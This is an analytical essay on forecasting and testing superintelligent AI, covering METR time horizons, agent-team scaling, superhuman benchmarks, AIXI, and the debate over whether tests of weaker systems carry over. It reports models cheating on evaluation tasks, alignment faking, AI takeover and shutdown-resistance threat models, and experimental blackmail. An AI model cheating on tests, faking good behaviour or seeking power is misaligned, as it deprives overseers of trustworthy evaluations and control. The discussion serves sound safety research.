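A shortage of tasks in the relevant range had caused problems with an earlier estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of those that take two to four. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved more than half of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

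In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tried to cheat on some of the tasks:

| How METR treated the attempts at cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR instead judged the model's ability using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This was reasonable, but it means GPT-5.6 Sol can't also serve as evidence that the trend continued.

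An August 2026 copy of METR's public list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and Metavert still noted the gap in October. The trend may have continued since the spring, but METR's current tests can't confirm it. Longer tasks would help but are expensive. To time five people on a one-month task, METR would have to pay for five months of skilled work, and some of the five might fail.

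Forecasters can try to go further by combining instruments. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well and converted one into the other:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The forecast horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast's formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, so the 17 weeks is only a rough figure. An error of 0.2 in the score is enough to double or halve the horizon.

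Extending the curve to superintelligence is just as easy. Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. One of those experts would work about 20,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to 20,000 takes fewer than 11 doublings, or between 2.6 and 5.7 years at the fastest and slowest rates above. But nobody has timed a person on a ten-year task, and one expert working for ten years is not equivalent to a whole research field. Human working time also can't measure the difficulty of a problem that no person could ever solve, so researchers need other tests for the superhuman range.

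### Whether more agents make a stronger system

A time horizon also leaves out what many systems could do together. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or programs could share them out. Yet Genewein and colleagues describe a very large group of cooperating AIs as one route to superintelligence. If effective computing grew tenfold a year for ten years, it could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more copies than there are people. How much such a group could achieve depends on how much each extra member adds.

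Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the team's design, its members worked separately, discussed the task as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator while also talking to each other. Each team got the same total amount of computing as a single agent.

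| Task | Change in success rate compared with a single agent, from worst to best team design |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Everyday office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the best design raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. Across all tasks and designs, the average effect was −0.3 per cent.

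The task explains much of the difference. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads the company's official filings and a third works out the effect on its business. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, place the blocks in a grid and craft the wall, in that order. When a team split this work, one agent looked up a recipe that any of them could have found instantly and another checked an inventory that all of them could see.

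Communication also became more expensive as teams grew. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of reasoning turns to the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the number of agents in a large team multiplies the turns needed by about 3.3. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, and the formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed computing budget, each agent in a larger team therefore has less left for the task itself. In tests of two Google models with up to nine agents, the weaker model did best with seven, and the stronger model did best with a smaller team when using the discussion design.

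*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found a similar pattern when agents built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (fragments of text) in teams of about eight, and larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total. The finding concerns token use, so it does not establish that the larger teams built worse applications.

The evidence that large groups of AIs will be inefficient is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues gave each trial a budget of only about 4,800 tokens and divided it among the members of a team. Someone building a superintelligent group would more likely give each new agent its own budget, as a company pays each new employee a salary. The experiments show that dividing a small budget often wastes it, but they don't test whether large groups are inefficient when the total budget grows with each agent.

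Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the agent already solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable pattern, and explain that such an agent leaves little room for improvement while coordination still adds overhead. Single agents would usually fail on the problems that would matter most for superintelligence, so teams would have plenty of room to do better.

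Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups could organise themselves better, for example by developing specialists or a hierarchy. They also suggest that agents might cooperate with less overhead if they exchanged internal signals instead of text. A better test would increase the budget in proportion to the number of agents, go from ten agents to a thousand or more, and use problems that no single agent can solve. It would also compare each group with one agent that had the whole budget.

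### Abilities and aims

The curves in this section project amounts and dates but do not specify which abilities a future system will have. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at arithmetic and the other at French. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their capability scores predicted and worse on one that requires understanding images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Both kinds of model can be placed on the same scale, but someone worried about computer crime would want to know whether a future model will be unusually good at programming.

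A time horizon hides similar differences. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects a model's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, than on tidy ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. A forecast for one kind of work therefore needs data from that kind of work, which nobody can collect for an ability that has not appeared yet.

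These instruments are even less informative about a model's aims. A model that aims to help its users and one that only pretends to could get identical scores on every benchmark. Even in METR's tests, ability and conduct were hard to separate. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from the trend in earlier models, but not how often it would cheat.

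Researchers could plot the rate of cheating from one model to the next and extend that line too. They would have to assume that they had caught most of the cheating, and that later models would not hide it better or reverse the trend. The graph would also leave out any kind of misconduct that no existing model has shown, because researchers would not know to count it.

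## Tests and theory that do not use people as the yardstick

Most tests of AI rely on people to write the questions, supply the correct answers or set the score to beat. These tests stop working above human level, because they saturate and experts may be unable to write harder problems and mark the answers. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They think it could slow AI progress, because developers cannot tell whether they have improved a system without a way to measure the improvement.

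Measuring how well a model predicts human writing still uses people as the yardstick. Even a model with more knowledge than any scientist would have to predict the mistakes in old textbooks to score well.

### Why no fixed list of questions is enough

Someone who had a superintelligent system might not notice. If they asked it only to shorten emails and fix small bugs, it would do about as well as an existing model, because such tasks leave little room to do better. Genewein and colleagues argue that people would need to give the system much more open-ended goals to recognise it as superintelligent. People would also need a benchmark of general superhuman ability, which nobody has designed.

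A finite list of questions can't establish general ability, because a program that had stored the answers would pass. Testers can guard against this by waiting until the system is finished and then drawing new tasks at random from a large collection. If the system passes all n tasks, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than about 3/n of the tasks in the collection. After 300 passes, that limit is about 1 per cent. The result applies only to that collection, whose contents somebody had to choose.

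Strong systems also find faults in tests. Automated scoring checks for behaviour its designers expected, so it can miss new behaviour that a large group of agents discovers. Genewein and colleagues count the July attack on Hugging Face as an example and doubt that such incidents are isolated. They suggest that AI could help watch for cheating. In the mathematics experiment where some agents staged a boycott, the objectors could not punish the cheats or contact the experimenters, and might have stopped the cheating if they could. Developers would still have to ensure that the cheats could not persuade the agents watching them to join in.

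### Contests, and problems written by AI

Head-to-head contests can test AI systems without anyone having to judge the quality of play, and they get harder as the opponents improve. Developers already use them to rate chess programs far above the human range. But each contest measures only skill at that contest, so a test of general ability would need many different games, preferably invented after the systems had finished training. The results might not produce a ranking, since one system can beat another by exploiting a single weakness, as KataGo's attackers did. A system that excels at defeating others could also be poor at working with them, and Genewein and colleagues leave open what a superhuman test of cooperation would look like.

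They also propose having one AI write problems for others to solve, to find a small set that separates the solvers as well as possible. With ten solvers, a problem that five of them solve separates 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, one that nine solve separates only 9, and one that all ten solve separates none. The problem-writer would therefore keep adjusting the difficulty so that about half the solvers succeed, however capable the group became.

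A problem-setter can sometimes pose problems that it could not solve itself. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. But few important problems can be built from a known answer in this way. A problem can also separate solvers for a bad reason, such as an ambiguous word or an obscure fact that only one company's training data contained. The resulting ranking would be reliable but would not measure intelligence.

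Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, excluded any question that an AI could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent right and its stronger model o1 got 8 per cent. The selection made low scores almost certain, so they were poor evidence of how far the models were from superintelligence. An AI that wrote test questions by searching for its rivals' weaknesses would produce the same effect much faster.

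### Compression and SuperARC

Compression provides tasks that need no human answers. A program can reproduce the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 by listing the numbers or by squaring each whole number in turn, but only squaring predicts that 36 comes next. For long sequences, a program that uses the rule is far shorter than one that lists every number, so the length of a system's program measures how much of the pattern the system has found.

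The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Testers can check a proposed program by running it, and can make the tasks harder without limit by using longer programs to generate the data. They cannot use data chosen at random, because almost none of it has a pattern. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

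SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues published in *Nature Communications*, generates tasks at controlled levels of this complexity. Hector Zenil, the senior author, told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that he wanted a test that did not treat human intelligence as the standard. He sees science as compression, because a theory of planetary motion is a short description of many observations.

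The team asked language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and others to find a compact description of some data, work backwards from data to the process behind it, and continue or generate short sequences. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the models mostly gave the equivalent of a program that prints the data back. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. Performance also fell when the team made a problem of the same type slightly more complex. Zenil told Nautilus that he took this drop as a sign that the models were piecing together things they had seen before.

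People also do worse on harder problems, so a decline does not by itself distinguish understanding from imitation. Zenil thinks newer models sometimes did worse than older ones because companies train them for tests based on human abilities, but a different answering style might also explain the drop. Repeating the test while letting every model write and run code would help show whether the models lacked the ability or had no good way to use it.

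The results are also old. King's College London announced them in April 2025, quoting the psychologist Gary Marcus as saying that language models were not moving towards real intelligence. In June 2026, Zenil told Nautilus that AI systems had proved decades-old mathematical conjectures in a very creative way. He credited the symbolic software that companies now connect to their models, an approach his team had recommended. He also said that the advocates of pattern matching and more data had been more right than he had expected. Zenil has a stake in the question because he founded a company that King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare.

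SuperARC has no ceiling at the human level, so it could in principle measure one superhuman skill. But Zenil's definition of superintelligence requires a system to be "flawless" at finding patterns and making every prediction that is possible. No computer can meet that standard, because no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data. A model can fall short of it and still be far ahead of every person. It would be more informative to show that a system regularly found shorter programs than any human expert had for the same data, which anyone could confirm by running them.

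Even that would be evidence about a narrow skill. Zenil says his team was not interested in conversation and accepts that people might not understand what such a system discovers. A machine that could only compress and predict would be a narrow superhuman system under definitions of superintelligence that require superiority across virtually all tasks.

### ASI-Bench and the gradual removal of instructions

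Genewein and colleagues also suggest using scientific progress as the test. Discovery draws on many abilities and is not limited by human ability, but major discoveries are rare. If one system made a discovery in a year and another made none, luck could easily explain the difference.

Smaller research projects give faster feedback. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 such projects as tasks, from 11 fields including biology, astronomy and robotics. The researchers started with more than 1,300 ideas and report spending over 31,000 person-hours writing, reviewing and testing the tasks. Each task has four versions with the same data, goal and scoring but different instructions.

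In one task, the AI receives snapshots of a pattern that changes over time and must predict how it will look later. The most detailed of the task's four versions provides the exact equation and a step-by-step method for solving it. The second describes only the general type of equation and suitable methods. The third provides only the data and the goal. The fourth adds distractions to the third, such as mistaken suggestions and chatter about sport.

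Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which the model runs code and organises its work. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Full instructions | Method only | Data and goal only | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, most reasoning | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
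| GPT-5.6 Sol, less reasoning | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro, lowest-scoring set-up | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

The average fell by 21.8 points when the models lost the detailed instructions, but by only another 2.5 when they also lost the name of the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to turn a method into a working procedure, rather than to choose one. Their own example suggests another explanation, because its full instructions include the equation that governs the pattern. Removing them takes away part of the answer as well as the procedure. The small further drop may mean that the models already knew the standard methods for such problems. If so, the benchmark does not show whether they could invent a new one.

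Scores also depended on the harness. MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16 points across the four versions in its developer's own harness and 23 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Cost was a poor guide to performance. Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper setting of GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same when given only the data and goal, but a full run cost about $2,728 with Opus 5 and $684 with Sol.

ASI-Bench cannot yet show that a system is superhuman. Each contributor must supply a program that generates the correct result, so a system earns full marks by matching work that people have already done. Zhou and colleagues also report no human scores, so nobody knows whether a typical scientist working in an unfamiliar field would score above or below 51.6. The models took well under an hour per task on average, and stronger ones have appeared since August.

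The design could be more useful than the current scores, because it compares each system with itself. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol with full instructions, but kept only 56 per cent of that score without them, while GPT-5.6 Sol kept 72 per cent. If a future system regularly did better when free to ignore the experts' method, that would suggest it had surpassed the experts who wrote the instructions. The tasks would need to allow results better than the reference answer, such as predictions of measurements that nobody has made yet.

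### Economic results and use of resources

Researchers could also measure what AI achieves in the economy, or how little energy, time or money it needs for a given result. Genewein and colleagues list both as indirect measures. Neither is limited to the human level, since a factory can keep becoming more productive after people no longer understand how.

Productivity depends on much more than intelligence, though. A mediocre system that a hundred million people use could raise output more than a brilliant one that its developer keeps for research. Prices, laws and the slow reorganisation of companies would also affect the figures, and the evidence would arrive long after the system. Efficiency is quicker to measure but can also mislead, since a pocket calculator uses less energy than a brain to do long division but is not superintelligent.

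### An average over every computable task

All these tests require someone to choose the games, sequences, projects or industries. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure that covers every task a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment includes the rules of a world and the rewards the agent can earn there. V is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

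An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. If describing a game of Go against a particular opponent took 1,000 bits, an agent that went from hopeless to unbeatable at it would gain less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ points. Complex environments matter only because there are so many of them. An agent has to do well in a great many to get a high score, so the score measures general ability.

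The measure still depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of each description. Theorists often ignore this because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, but a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Someone could invent a language in which that game of Go takes a single bit. The game would then have a weight of one half, and AlphaGo Zero, which can do nothing else, would get at least half of the maximum score.

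Critics also object that the average over all possible worlds is not what matters in the actual one. Researchers could include only tasks that people care about, but then they would again have to choose the tasks. As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and letting a learning system infer which patterns are common.

### AIXI as an upper limit

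Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, weighted as in the formula. It discards hypotheses that do not fit what it observes, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

Suppose a light has alternated between red and green twenty times. One hypothesis is that it always alternates, and another is that it alternates a hundred times and then stays red. Both fit the observations, but if the second takes ten more bits to describe, AIXI assigns it a probability 1,024 times lower. AIXI also explores without a separate rule. It tries an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later, and stops when there is nothing useful left to learn.

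No other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This limits how quickly any system, including a superintelligent one, can learn from data, but only on average. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. A real system could therefore outperform AIXI on the fairly small set of tasks that people care about, and AIXI's score would not show how useful such a system could be.

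No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can determine which of the infinitely many hypotheses will ever produce a prediction. Simplified versions can run and improve with more computing power, but a version that searched every program up to a given length would need about twice as much computing for each extra bit of program length. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't show how to build a good one.

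AIXI also ignores the fact that a real machine is part of its environment. It models only computable environments, and since it is not computable itself, it cannot be part of any environment it models. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that an action would damage the computer it runs on, or that another AIXI is acting in the same world. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like themselves. This extension is more relevant than the original theory to whether a superintelligent system would resist shutdown or cooperate with another.

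### What physics and mathematics rule out

Other limits apply whatever the design of the system. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, and this table gives an example of each, with two for fundamental physics:

| Source of the limit | What is impossible | What may still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics: speed of light | Sending a message to Mars in less than three minutes | Thinking very fast in one place |
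| Fundamental physics: energy | Erasing a bit at room temperature with less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Computing far more efficiently than today's chips |
| Real time | Observing ten years of a drug's effects in a day | Replacing some trials with accurate simulations |
| Physical manipulation | Building every logically possible arrangement of matter with limited space and energy, or building anything instantly | Building many useful things, and building them faster than people do |
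| Incomplete information | Forecasting a chaotic system far ahead from rough measurements | Measuring better, or steering the system instead of forecasting it |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain problems both exactly and quickly (if a widely believed conjecture is true) | Solving many cases, or coming close |
| Logic | Deciding for every program whether it will ever stop | Deciding it for a large number of programs |

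The right-hand column shows why these limits are hard to use. We cannot work out from the speed of light, for example, whether a superintelligent system could stop ageing, simulate an entire human brain or restore the climate of 1750. The limits on experiments are more informative, and suggest that medicine would advance more slowly than mathematics, because a system can check a proof in minutes but may have to wait years to see whether a treatment works.

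### Perfect chess and good chess

Genewein and colleagues rule out provably perfect chess, even for a superintelligent system, because the search would be too large. As far as anyone knows they are right, but they assume that nobody will find a big enough shortcut. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations to prove that perfect play leads to a draw, because they could ignore most of the positions. Chess has vastly more positions, so a similar shortcut would not be nearly enough.

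The limit on perfect play also makes no difference to anyone who plays against a computer, since programs already beat every human champion without playing perfectly. Someone in 1950 who knew only that perfect chess was out of reach could not have predicted this. Similarly, a proof that no system can find the perfect design for a drug or a power grid would not show that people could match the designs a system does find.

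A more useful theorem would show that even a good approximation is out of reach. Some results of this kind exist. One concerns dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of problems that most experts believe to be hard can be solved exactly and quickly. OpenAI says its model proved the conjecture in October.

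Even this applies only to the worst cases, and a system might do much better on real networks. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists understand limits on approximation much less well than limits on exact solutions. Research on compression suggests that part of this gap may never close. A short program can often reproduce data roughly, but no general method can predict how rough the best short version will be without running the programs. The same may be true of many practical problems. If so, the only way to learn how well a system can do with a given amount of computing is to test it.

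## Whether findings about weaker systems carry over

Researchers hope to learn about superintelligent AI by studying systems that people can still switch off. This works only if the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the two will differ in at least one crucial way, and that nobody can safely test how much this matters.

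### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and expanded on it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. They divide the development of AI into a time before it could kill everyone if it tried, and a time after. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems that are too weak to overpower people.
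2. What people most need to know is how a system behaves once it is strong enough to overpower them.
3. To get from the experiments to that knowledge, researchers need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it gains power, and they cannot have tested the theory on a system that powerful.
4. If the theory is wrong, the first failure may kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

They conclude that developers must align a superintelligent system (give it aims that are safe for people) without ever thoroughly testing their methods in the conditions that matter.

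Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on tests of weaker AI systems to testing a co-worker called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The townspeople could still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour in the town would prove little about how he would rule the country.

Researchers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, to learn how a stronger one might act with a real chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is dumb enough to fall for the trick. An AI that is told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. With a good enough theory of cognition, researchers might instead read a system's intentions from its internal states. But a superintelligent system may work very differently inside from the ones they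 studied, especially if other AIs designed it.

Their example of a good theory that fails in new conditions is Newtonian mechanics. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is wrong by less than one part in a hundred million. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. Engineers who had tested the formula only at low speeds would have had almost no warning of this error. But Newton's laws were also accurate enough to send astronauts to the Moon. The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail outside the range in which it was tested, but not how often this happens.

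### Failures that nobody can repair

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes to explain why careful testing may not be enough. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded. Engineers understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions for that long.

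A plan to fix problems later can also fail. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. Similarly, developers can't rely on correcting an AI later if its fault is that it resists correction.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, replies that a failure can be final without being likely. Someone who drinks deadly poison from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake, but new bottles almost never contain poison. People also sometimes succeed at something complicated on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, by practising in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI is that no such practice is possible, which he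 treats as a separate claim that needs its own support.

### Whether gradual progress helps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar range, which would give people time to notice problems and correct them. They argue that this already works, and that OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

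Gradual progress should help developers correct most faults. If a model misunderstands instructions, they can fix the next one and see whether the fault returns. But gradual progress helps less with a system that behaves well only because a rebellion would fail. Two successive models may be almost equally capable, yet only the second would win a conflict with people. If both judged their chances correctly, the first model's behaviour would not show that the second would rebel.

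Such systems might misjudge their strength, however. Suppose each generation has a 20 per cent chance of overestimating its strength and making an attempt that people defeat. Over five generations, the chance of at least one failed attempt is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If progress is so fast that only one generation falls in that range, the chance is 20 per cent. Slower progress therefore makes a warning more likely, although five models from one company might all misjudge their strength in the same way, or all judge it correctly.

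Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still be too fast. In 1940 the German army crossed into France one battalion after another, but France had no time between battalions to rebuild its defences. By the same reasoning, the time between generations of AI matters less than whether people can find and fix a fault before the next generation arrives.

The dangerous point may also come without any one system being far ahead of the others. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity:

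| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower people | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs acting together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Harder, because cutting communication between them is not enough |
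| Long-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

A war could trigger the third kind, because many AIs might see a better chance of success at the same time. Testing one system alone would reveal little about this. Carlsmith also warns that people won't necessarily know when they have reached such a point.

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether people will learn enough from weaker systems in time. Critics often take him to mean that experiments on these systems are useless, but he rejects this reading. In *AGI Ruin*, his earlier list of the dangers, he wrote that he did not claim any of the difficulties was impossible to solve. In the discussion of his 2026 post, one critic proposes treating each level of capability as carrying some risk of an irreversible catastrophe. On this view, work on weaker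 systems reduces that risk by an amount that depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. The critic expects a substantial reduction and says that Yudkowsky has not explained why it would be small, but neither of them offers a measurement.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith accepts the core of the problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", and breaks it into parts that researchers might solve. Developers can train and test an AI in situations where it has no opportunity to do catastrophic harm, but they need it to keep behaving well when it has that opportunity.

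He does not think this is always hard. Carlsmith has a best friend, also called Bob, and is confident that Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. With AI, he sees five things that make such confidence harder to achieve:

- People may be unable to tell whether the AI behaved well even in a safe test, for example whether it was honest.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away. Companies have not managed to make models immune to jailbreaks.
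- Some situations are unavailable for testing, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer.
- The AI may be working against the tests.
- Researchers understand little of what happens inside it.

Also, fewer tests are safe to run as systems improve. Researchers can safely talk to a model that is bad at manipulating people, but talking to one that is extremely good at it may be dangerous.

Carlsmith would first make sure that an AI follows instructions in safe situations, and then that it is not faking good behaviour to mislead its developers. Some risk would remain, since new conditions could change its behaviour in ways that nobody, including the AI, intended. But researchers could study similar changes safely, for example by training a model only on tasks where cheating earns small rewards, then testing it on tasks where cheating earns large ones.

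Carlsmith thinks behavioural experiments could achieve a lot, because researchers have more control over an AI than psychologists have ever had over their subjects. They can run an AI through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the whole set after each stage of training. However, this depends on detecting faked good behaviour, and he says the methods for preventing such faking could easily fail.

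Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how durable an AI's good motives would be. According to *Sharp left turn discourse*, optimists expect that an AI robustly motivated to be helpful would stay helpful in a wide range of new situations. Pessimists doubt that the motive would survive if the AI kept developing new ideas and finding new options. Researchers could partly test this by letting a weak system learn from its own work for months and measuring how its behaviour drifts.

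### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues also object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares argue, saying that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence from an actual superintelligent system, which they agree would be unreasonable. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with this objection.

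Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away any person's good behaviour. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people trust the cookies partly because they have long experience of colleagues, and nobody has experience of how superintelligent systems behave after a record of good conduct.

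How strongly passing tests suggests that a model is friendly depends on how often a model only pretending to be friendly would pass them. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be reliably friendly or pretending. If a pretender would pass each test as often as a friendly model, the odds stay even however many tests the model passes. But if a friendly model passes 99 per cent of tests and a pretender passes 90 per cent, fifty passes in a row raise the odds of friendliness to (0.99/0.90)⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. Passing many tests can therefore be strong evidence against a pretence that sometimes slips, but not against one that always matches a friendly model's behaviour.

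Optimists claim that a friendly system will stay friendly once it can overpower people. Like the pessimists' claim, this predicts good behaviour today, so good behaviour today can't settle which side is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares make two separate claims. The first is that methods that work on weaker systems might fail on a superintelligent one. This claim is about what tests can establish, and it needs only a plausible way for the two to differ. The second, in a passage of the book that Barnett and colleagues quote, is that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The before-and-after argument supports only the first claim. The second needs a theory of what training does to an AI, and it is reasonable to demand evidence for that claim.

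Yudkowsky and Soares base that theory partly on evolution, which did not produce people who want only what spreads their genes. People's love of ice cream, for example, would have been hard to predict from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which don't store what the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so they expect it to produce the intended behaviour much more reliably. This is a strong objection to the comparison. But developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and a safe system could look the same to them as one that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

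The two sides also read the existing evidence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models blackmailing people in experiments, cheating at programming tasks or encouraging users' delusions, and say their theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour and that it is rare. They may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but human motives would not make a very powerful system safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust Bob as dictator, even though he is human.

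Both sides could make their theories easier to test by publishing forecasts before each new model comes out. They could predict, for example, how often it will cheat when it thinks nobody is checking, and whether training against one kind of cheating will reduce another. If the two sides' forecasts were similar, that would at least show that their disagreement is about later systems.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

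In an essay for a contest on the risks of AI, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it may be impossible to predict the behaviour of a system more intelligent than oneself. If so, no theory could reliably connect experiments on weaker systems to a superintelligent one.

People can often predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. An amateur can't say where AlphaGo will play next, but can safely predict that it will beat another amateur. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every action. But to predict the result, people have to know what the system is trying to achieve, and they can't simply look this up in a trained system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to seek out red, in which case it might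 start painting the ground if given red paint.

Moves and results are also easier to separate in Go than elsewhere. AlphaGo's moves affect only the board, so nobody minds which ones it uses to win. If a company asked a superintelligent system to double its profits, its managers might be confident that the system would succeed but still need to know whether it would commit fraud to do so. They wouldn't need to foresee every step, only to know that none would be unacceptable.

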